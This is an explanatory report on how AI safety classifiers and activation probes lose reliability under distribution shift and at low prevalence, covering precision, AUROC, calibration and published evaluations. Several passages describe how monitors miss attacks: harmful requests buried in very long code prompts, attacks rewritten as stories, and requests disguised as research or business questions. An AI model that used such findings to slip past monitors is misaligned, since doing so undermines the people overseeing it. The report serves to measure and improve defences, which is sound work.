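# Distribution shift and the reliability of safety classifiers on rare, high-stakes inputs

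## What is a safety classifier, and what is distribution shift?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message to or from an AI system for danger and flags the message when the score passes a threshold. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their assistants because training an assistant to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable enough by itself. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting examples of dangerous and harmless messages, labeling them and fitting a model to the labels. The messages it later receives may look quite different from those examples, and the general term for this difference is distribution shift.

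*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training set were short prompts that security experts had picked and labelled, plus some synthetic conversations. For testing, the team placed other harmful requests before, after or between whole repositories of program code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One classifier missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. The team made the long prompts for testing, but programmers do paste large amounts of code into chat assistants, and the training set contained nothing like that. When the team trained the same design on long prompts as well, it missed only about 1% of the long attacks, so the earlier failure came from the missing training examples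 rather than from a limit of the design.

### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023) set the pattern. Its input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and the probability of that token serves as the score. Meta's team trained it on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Guard models have since been trained on more data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports 1.19 million training samples, some from human annotators and some synthetic.

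An activation probe never reads the text. As a language model processes a message, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer, often near the middle, as its input. In the simplest version, each token *j* has activations *x<sub>j</sub>*, and training finds a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

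score = σ( (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> w·x<sub>j</sub> + b )

is high for dangerous messages and low for harmless ones. Here *n* is the number of tokens and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The formula also shows how a long prompt can defeat a probe: fifty harmful tokens among a million make up one part in 20,000 of the average. In Kramár and colleagues' tests a probe of this plain averaging type missed 99% of the long attacks. The one that missed 88% was an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

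Probes are popular because they need little extra compute. They reuse activations that the monitored model already computes, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a millionth of the compute of a separate language model.

The remaining kind, the prompted language model, needs no labelled training set. A developer gives a general-purpose model instructions and the message, and asks it for a verdict. Kramár and colleagues parse the answer, so there is no threshold to set. To get a score, McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two possible continuations, one calling the message high-stakes and the other low-stakes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes a model partway between a prompted model and a guard model. OpenAI trained it to label content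 under whatever policy the developer supplies, but acknowledges in its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

If a classifier uses a threshold, someone has to choose it. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on held-out data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions. The data don't determine these weights, which reflect how serious the company considers each kind of error.

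### Measuring the errors

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 messages, of which 100 are dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of dangerous messages that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the other 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous, 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are dangerous. Prevalence is 10% in this table, far higher than in most real traffic.

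All four figures describe performance at a single threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random dangerous message scores higher than a random harmless one. If two dangerous messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the dangerous message scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

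A classifier can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the thresholds people would use in practice. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes messages, and the best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55%.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Each input *x* has a label *y*, either dangerous or harmless. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each input occurs with each label. Distribution shift means that the data the classifier sees in use come from a different distribution, q(x, y). This definition is too loose to be much use, since it would even cover every label flipping, so researchers sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The scheme below follows *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*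 (2021), a thesis on the subject.

| Kind | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y∣x) | q(x) p(y∣x) |
| Change in prevalence (label shift) | p(y) p(x∣y) | q(y) p(x∣y) |
| Change in what the label means (concept shift) | p(x) p(y∣x) | p(x) q(y∣x) |
| Change in subgroups (subpopulation shift) | Σ α<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(x, y) | Σ β<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(x, y) |

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cyberattack hidden in a million tokens of code is a safety example, because the request is just as dangerous there as on its own. A classical remedy is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common it is in use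 than in training. This can help when the training set has too few inputs of some kind, but not when it has none, because there are no examples to weight.

Prevalence changes almost whenever a classifier leaves the laboratory. About 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's dataset were unsafe, and McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets at exactly half. A public chat service would expect nothing like that. If dangerous messages look the same as before and there are merely fewer of them, recall and the false positive rate carry over and precision falls. The mix in the training data matters too. Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard model more permissive, so that it moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. (A later passage of the same report pairs extra safe examples with the stricter model, so the direction is less certain than the effect.)

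Sometimes the correct label changes even though the input does not. The 2021 thesis gives the example of "queer", which may be a slur or a speaker's own word for themselves, and the text alone often doesn't show which. Differences between safety policies create the same problem. If a user hints at suicide and an assistant replies kindly but without a link to a health service, Llama Guard's policy counts the reply as a violation, even if it is "entirely supportive". Qwen3Guard's policy on self-harm covers content that advocates it, encourages it or details methods, so the same reply would seem to pass. A classifier that had learned one policy perfectly would make errors under the other.

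Qwen Team's results show how much a classifier's score can depend on what a benchmark counts as unsafe. Their models have a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode treats as unsafe and a loose mode treats as safe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

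In subpopulation shift, the data is a mixture of groups whose shares change from α<sub>i</sub> in training to β<sub>i</sub> in use. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of such shifts, distinguishes groups whose share changes from groups missing from training, and typically measures a model by its performance on the group where it does worst. The Llama Guard dataset shows why the worst group matters. Of its 13,997 prompts, 89 concern suicide and self-harm and 166 concern guns and illegal weapons, a category that includes biological and chemical weapons. A classifier could get all 89 suicide and self-harm prompts wrong and lose only 0.6 percentage points of overall accuracy.

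Harmful jobs for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer on their own, are probably close to absent from the training data of safety classifiers. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits such jobs into steps that look innocent one at a time. Even with all the steps in view, the best guard model flagged 27% of the jobs. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each flagged between 15% and 17%, and *AgentHazard* infers that the limit lies in the training data rather than model size. That is plausible, since a thirteenfold increase in size made almost no difference, but the comparison did not include a guard model retrained on such jobs, which would test the inference directly.

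Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. A new group of users, for example, changes both the inputs and the prevalence of harmful ones, and may also mean different things by the same words.

### Why the usual guarantees lapse

Standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the labelled examples. Learning theory then promises that, given enough examples, the error on the sample will be close to the error on new inputs, provided the new inputs come from the same distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what survives when they do not. Leaving aside a term for sample size, a classifier *h* that learned from a source S and meets a target T satisfies

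ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the source, which developers routinely measure. The second reflects how easily a classifier of a related type could tell source inputs from target inputs, and developers can estimate it using only unlabelled data. The last, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the chosen family could achieve on both distributions. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, which are missing for rare dangers.

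The bound can also be uninformative. If a simple model can separate the two sets of inputs perfectly, ½ d alone reaches 1, so the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 100%. A simple model could separate short prompts from million-token prompts almost perfectly.

A classifier can fail under covariate shift even though the labelling rule stays fixed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give a small example. The training inputs lie on a line at odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled 0, while the target inputs lie at the even multiples and are all labelled 1. No point changes its label, and the two sets interleave so finely that every stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each. A classifier that cuts the line at one point can be perfect on the training inputs and wrong on nearly all the target inputs. The paper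 proves that even when the shift is covariate and the inputs match closely, no algorithm without labels from the target is guaranteed to succeed.

These are worst cases, and classifiers do not always collapse. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic messages and got that AUROC above 0.91 on mostly human-written text. But they used GPT-4o to label both the training and test data, and they dropped the ambiguous cases, so their test covers a change in the inputs far better than a change in what the label means.

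### Natural shift and adversarial search

In the natural shift described so far, the new inputs differ because users, topics or formats differ, and they would be the same whichever classifier was running. An adversary looks for inputs that this particular classifier gets wrong, so q depends on *h*, and fixing one weakness leads the adversary to look for another.

Kramár and colleagues tested both kinds of shift. A redesigned probe cut the miss rate on long prompts from 88% to 3%, without training on any long prompts. They also had a language model rewrite each short attack as a story containing the same request. The original attention probe missed 43% of these stories, and the redesigned one missed 42%. This report is mainly about natural shift, and a low miss rate under natural shift is little evidence of how well a classifier will hold up against someone who keeps trying to get past it.

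### Rare, high-stakes inputs and their labels

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. By that standard, many high-stakes messages are common, such as questions about investments or medicines. The harder cases are both high-stakes and rare, such as a serious request for help with a weapon or a message from a user in a suicidal crisis. They make up the high-stakes part of the tail, the kinds of input that seldom occur in use.

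Labelled examples of rare, high-stakes inputs are scarce, partly because random sampling finds so few. If one message in 100,000 is relevant, it takes a random sample of about 100,000 messages to find one. Searching with an existing classifier is quicker, but it mostly finds the kinds that the classifier already recognises. Labelling also takes expertise. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity specialists, and Meta relied on its in-house red team, the staff who attack its models to find faults. Dangerous responses are even scarcer, because well-trained assistants refuse to write them. Qwen Team had to generate theirs with base models, which have not had that training.

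So developers make up examples. Qwen Team told a language model to write prompts around keywords such as "TNT" and "black powder", and paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The first high-stakes messages that McKenzie and colleagues generated with GPT-4o relied on a few telltale words, so they had to rebuild the process and filter the results. For developers who still lack the samples to train a classifier for each risk, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model that reads a policy.

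A few real examples can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe trained only on synthetic data by using just 32 labelled messages, half of them high-stakes, from the setting where it would run.

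## Why does an accurate classifier give unreliable answers about rare inputs?

If dangerous inputs are very rare, nearly all of a classifier's alarms can be false, even when it was trained on good examples and has low error rates.

### Precision at low prevalence

Write π for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Out of all messages, the classifier correctly flags a share π*r* and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)*f*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a flagged message is dangerous, which is the precision:

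precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 10 of them dangerous, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous messages, but it also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. So only 9 of roughly 10,009 flags are right, a precision of 0.09%, even though the classifier classifies 99% of messages correctly.

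Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms and raises precision to about 1.8%. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 10 dangerous messages at the original false positive rate would only raise precision to 0.1%. Half the flags would be right only if the false positive rate fell to about 9 in a million.

This problem arose earlier in computer security, with systems that scan logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each of which left traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 were evidence of an intrusion. Even a system that caught all of them would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Several of the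 systems whose published results he compared had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The fallacy in the title is ignoring the base rate, another name for prevalence, when judging what an alarm means.

Axelsson admitted that his frequencies were guesses. He also worried about the person who has to read the alarms. Based on research on operators of power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

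Because dangerous messages are so rare, almost all unflagged messages would be harmless even if the classifier caught nothing. In the example, about 990,000 messages pass without a flag and one of them is dangerous, so 99.9999% of the unflagged messages are harmless. If the classifier flagged nothing, the figure would still be 99.999%.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does with flagged messages. If it refuses to answer them, it rejects 10,000 harmless messages to block nine dangerous ones. If it passes them to a slower, more expensive classifier, that classifier checks only 1% of traffic, and dangerous messages are 90 times as common there as in traffic overall. McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probes as this kind of initial filter. A second classifier with the same error rates would keep about 8 of the 9 real alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, for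 a precision of about 7.5%. That calculation optimistically assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but a chemistry student's question about explosives could easily cause a false alarm in both.

### How AUROC hides poor recall

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. False positive rates below 1% take up the leftmost hundredth of that plot, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A classifier that scores 1% of harmless messages higher than any dangerous message, but ranks everything else perfectly, has an AUROC of 0.99. In the million-message service, this classifier would rank 10,000 harmless messages above every dangerous one, and it would catch no dangerous messages at any false positive rate below 1%.

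A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). One detector, MTK, had a mean AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3. It caught 74% of the attacks when the threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts, but only 17% at a 1% rate. No internal detector averaged more than 42% at the 1% setting on any of the four models.

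AUROC can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a crude filter that only measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. On Llama 2, its mean AUROC was 0.574, not much better than chance, while MTK's was 0.935. But at the 1% setting, the filter caught 17% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. The filter is useless against fluent prompts, but it gives very high scores to attacks that contain strings of gibberish, and only very high scores pass a strict threshold.

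Recall can also change abruptly with the threshold. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were clustered just below the stricter threshold. The AUROC for that family, 0.942, does not show this jump.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more useful measure, and the 43% figure for the high-stakes probe is an example. The tester sets the threshold so that only a chosen share α of harmless messages score above it, then measures the share of dangerous messages that do. Partial AUROC covers a range of thresholds instead. It is the area under the same curve from a false positive rate of 0 up to α, and dividing it by α gives the average recall over that range. The imaginary classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 has a partial AUROC of zero for false positive rates up to 1%. *DACTYL*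 (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, used a variant of partial AUROC to choose a classifier for student essays, on the grounds that parts of the full curve have no practical use.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when the danger is very rare. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at 1%, 5% and 10% because harmless prompts dominate real traffic, but a 1% rate produced the 10,000 false alarms in the example. Testers probably don't go lower because measuring lower rates requires far more harmless data. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on about 1,000 user prompts, so the ten highest-scoring prompts determined the 1% threshold. That sample is too small to set a 0.05% threshold, since 0.05% of 1,000 prompts is half a prompt.

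### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before they classify a message. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared the same models with and without this step. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but in a version of Llama 3 that they trained as a safety classifier, it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

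Researchers traced the loss of recall at low false positive rates to overconfidence. In one case, the model first gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. When many harmless messages score that high, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the dangerous messages. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a guard model for text and images gave 99.8% of messages a score of practically zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

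Chegini and colleagues found that when models stated their confidence as a number, those numbers gave zero recall at the 1% rate on several benchmarks, partly because models use only a few round values. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better, though the published comparison covers detecting false statements, not harmful content. Reasoning did not always lower recall, and on one set of questions about Covid it raised recall at the 1% rate from 27% to 71%.

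### Choosing a threshold by cost

Ten thousand false alarms for nine catches may still be a good bargain if a miss is costly enough. Let c<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, c<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that a particular message is dangerous. Flagging the message costs (1 − *p*)c<sub>FP</sub> on average, and letting it through costs *p*c<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is at least as cheap when

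*p* ≥ c<sub>FP</sub> / (c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub>)

If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is a 1 in 10,001 chance that it is dangerous, or about 0.01%. Suppose ten messages in a million are dangerous, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm. With no classifier, the ten misses add up to 100,000 units. A classifier that has a 1% false positive rate and misses one of the ten reduces the total to about 20,000 units, half from false alarms and half from the miss. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 500 but lower recall to 40%. Precision would rise to about 0.8%, but total harm would triple to 60,500 units. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to tighten a threshold.

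The rule simplifies by treating every false alarm as equally harmful. If reviewers have stopped reading the alarms, as Axelsson feared, later false alarms do more harm than early ones.

Some developers weight the error rates directly, so their weights include an unstated assumption about how common attacks are. Kramár and colleagues, for example, gave the most weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic, but they did not necessarily consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Suppose a developer gives the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. The developer is then treating one miss as being as bad as about 10,000 false alarms if one message in 100,000 is an attack, but only about 10 if one in 100 is.

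The cost rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 of the messages with a stated probability of 0.01% really are dangerous. Checking this takes a lot of labelling, because even 100,000 messages with that score would contain only about ten dangerous ones. Small errors in *p* can also greatly increase the total cost. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.005% to messages whose true rate of danger is 0.05%. The rule lets them all through, and every 10,000 of them contain five dangerous messages, at a cost of 50,000 units. Flagging all 10,000 would have cost just under 10,000 units.

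### Correcting for prevalence

Classifiers seldom produce such small probabilities unaided. Developers often train them on roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages, so the output is a probability for a world in which half of all messages are dangerous. Converting it to real traffic is easiest with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*). Bayes' rule splits the odds that a message is dangerous into two factors. One is the likelihood ratio, or how much more typical the message is of dangerous messages than of harmless ones. The other is the odds of danger before anyone looks at the message, which depend only on prevalence. If dangerous and harmless messages each look the way they did in training, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and only the factor for prevalence has to change:

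odds in use = classifier's odds × [π<sub>use</sub> / (1 − π<sub>use</sub>)] ÷ [π<sub>train</sub> / (1 − π<sub>train</sub>)]

For a balanced training set, the last bracket equals 1. An output of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the corrected odds are about 1 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.1%. The classifier would have to output 99.999% for the message to have a 50% chance of being dangerous.

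The same conversion turns the rule for weighing misses against false alarms into a threshold on the classifier's original output. The table assumes that the training set is balanced and that one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

| Prevalence in use | Flag when the classifier's output is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The rarity of dangerous inputs raises the threshold for flagging one, while the harm of missing one lowers it, so the resulting thresholds look quite ordinary. But they change a lot if the prevalence estimate is off by a factor of ten, which is an easy mistake to make when the danger is rare.

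*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that is especially simple to correct for prevalence. The model estimates how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each explain the text, and its score *s* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The function σ(*s*) converts this score to a probability, on the stated assumption that the two classes are equally common. If unsafe text has some other prevalence π, the probability is σ(*s* + log(π/(1 − π))). At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, this correction subtracts about 11.5 from every score.

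The correction does not change how the messages are ranked, so it cannot improve AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate. It also fails if dangerous messages in deployment look different from those in training, because then the likelihood ratio is wrong too.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

In this literature, "calibrated" can describe either a classifier's probabilities or the error rates that a fixed threshold produces. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the second meaning and distinguishes it from the first. A developer who only wants a certain false positive rate can find the threshold by counting how many harmless messages score above it, even if the scores are not correct as probabilities. The cost rule and the prevalence correction do need accurate probabilities.

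The usual measure of that is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts verdicts into bins by the model's confidence in them, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on assistants' responses (MD-Judge). Most of the models whose confidence they plotted gave the majority of their verdicts 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%,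 but its confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

Overconfidence in that range is especially harmful when the danger is rare. On the balanced scale, 91% and 99% both look nearly certain, but the odds and the corrected probabilities differ by a factor of ten. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With T = 2, an output of 99% becomes 91%. The verdicts do not change, but choosing T requires labelled data that resemble the traffic.

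Liu and colleagues chose T on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest, which reduced most models' average error only slightly. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures how strongly the model favours each label when given an empty input, such as a single space, and divides out that bias. This lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. A related method estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled messages, and they suspect it did badly because the mix of labels varied between benchmarks. Live traffic would be an extreme case of this problem, because nearly every message is harmless.

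Later results vary. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the smallest Llama Guard 3 model had an ECE of 28% on a benchmark of responses, and training it to give consistent verdicts on paraphrases left its ECE between 26% and 29%. Lek and colleagues report 8.75% for their model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports the lowest ECE, 4.3%, for a guard model that gives a verdict without reasoning. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%.

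Even an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% is weak evidence that a classifier's probabilities are accurate in the low range that matters for rare dangers. If a classifier gives messages a 0.01% chance of being dangerous when the true figure is 0.1%, it understates the risk tenfold but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to ECE. Benchmarks with a few thousand messages are also too small to reveal this error.

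Ranking seems to hold up better than calibration on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right and tested them on 13 datasets held out of training. AUROC stayed high for all of them, but the lowest ECE was 20.6%. A developer could use such scores to decide which messages a person should read first, but would need new labels before using them in the cost rule.

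## How much do classifiers lose on unfamiliar data?

When dangerous inputs are rare, a classifier produces many false alarms even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. On unfamiliar data, those two rates change as well. In published tests, the share of dangerous inputs that a classifier missed rose by less than half a percentage point in some cases and by more than 80 points in others, depending on how the data had changed and how the classifier was designed.

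### Guard models on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 (800 harmful and 500 harmless) came from published collections, including the benchmark JailbreakBench. Young wrote the other 145 for the test, many as plausible questions from a researcher, a business or a customer. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones.

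That 57-point drop is between two sets with different shares of harmful prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, against 93% of the new ones, so a guard model that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall is a fairer comparison because it counts only harmful prompts. Young's published totals determine recall to within a few points, because only ten of the new prompts are harmless. The last two columns of the table give the recall ranges for the nine models with separate public and new scores.

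| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
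| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Five models did get much worse at catching harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard, for example, went from catching nine in ten to about one in three. Four other models lost little or nothing, but they were also weak on the public prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, caught only 4.5% of the harmful prompts across both sets.

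Meta's smaller model caught more than twice as many harmful prompts as its larger one, but it passed only 64% of the harmless prompts, against 97% for the larger one. Young suggests that small guard models may generalise better, but a model that flags more freely would produce the same pattern even if it were no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The test does not show why the five models got worse. Young suspects that some of them had seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that the new prompts differ in style. JailbreakBench contains blunt requests, such as one for instructions to hack into a corporate network, and the ten models together let through between 8% and 24% of its harmful prompts, depending on the category. They let through 74% of the new prompts disguised as research and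 87% of those disguised as business questions. Testing the models on new prompts written in JailbreakBench's blunt style would help separate the two explanations. If they still did worse than on the public prompts, that would point to memorisation, because the style would be familiar.

Some of the prompts labelled as attacks are also debatable. One is a request for a refund after the deadline because the customer's grandmother has died. Another is a question about how a company detects gradual wear in its machinery, on the pretext of testing its defences against tampering. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model whose policy covers violence, crime and self-harm could correctly allow the refund request. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from a change in what the label means. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. With 145 prompts, the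 margin of error is about 8 points.

Part of a measured loss can come from how the tester words the instructions. Young ran five of the models with seven prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

Two models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's model did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. When given a request for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, the IBM model wrote the article. A service that relies on a guard model's verdicts therefore needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict.

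### A detector that fell from perfect to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop when they compared small, fast detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to take control of an AI system). In *GuardNet*, they tested protectai-v2 alongside their own detector, GuardNet. Protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the test, but 0.000 on the 200 harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

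F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is zero when a detector catches no harmful requests. At the threshold behind this result, protectai-v2 flagged one of the 100 harmless requests and none of the 100 harmful ones. The zero must be the F1 at a single fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues label it the best F1 over all thresholds. The best F1 would be at least 0.667, because a threshold low enough to flag all 200 requests would give a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

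Neves and colleagues see the collapse as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised attacks from its training data. A simpler explanation is that the test may have measured the wrong skill. JailbreakBench's harmful requests are plain, such as a request for a phishing email, with no trick wrapped around them. A detector trained to spot injected instructions would find none there, and passing the requests would be correct for that task. Neves and colleagues do not describe the detector's training data, so their results fit either explanation. Running the detector again on the same 100 requests, wrapped in prompt injections, would help to distinguish between the two.

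GuardNet fell from an F1 of 0.923 to 0.714, which is only slightly better than flagging everything. It caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model that the team prompted for a verdict, reached 0.828. It had no special training in attacks, but its general training had presumably covered phishing emails.

### Probes trained on synthetic messages

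Activation probes have lost less performance, at least as measured by AUROC, on test data very different from their training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on messages written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of them written by people: conversations with an AI assistant, requests involving software tools, medical transcripts, dialogues between doctors and patients, texts about mental health, and red-team prompts.

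McKenzie and colleagues used part of the first four datasets to choose among probe designs and kept the last two separate, so those two are the stricter test. On the red-team prompts, the probes beat every language-model classifier except Llama-3.3-70B itself. On the mental health texts, the probes did worse than nearly all of those classifiers, and the researchers say they do not know why. None of the six datasets specifically tests the detection of suicidal crises, but the mental health texts come closest.

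The loss looks worse in the best probe's recall, which was 43% at a 1% false positive rate, than in the mean AUROC, which was above 0.91. Recall at that rate was low on every dataset except the medical transcripts. It is also imprecise on the smaller datasets. The doctor–patient set has 86 test messages, half of them low-stakes, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to less than half a message. One odd low-stakes dialogue could set the threshold for the whole dataset.

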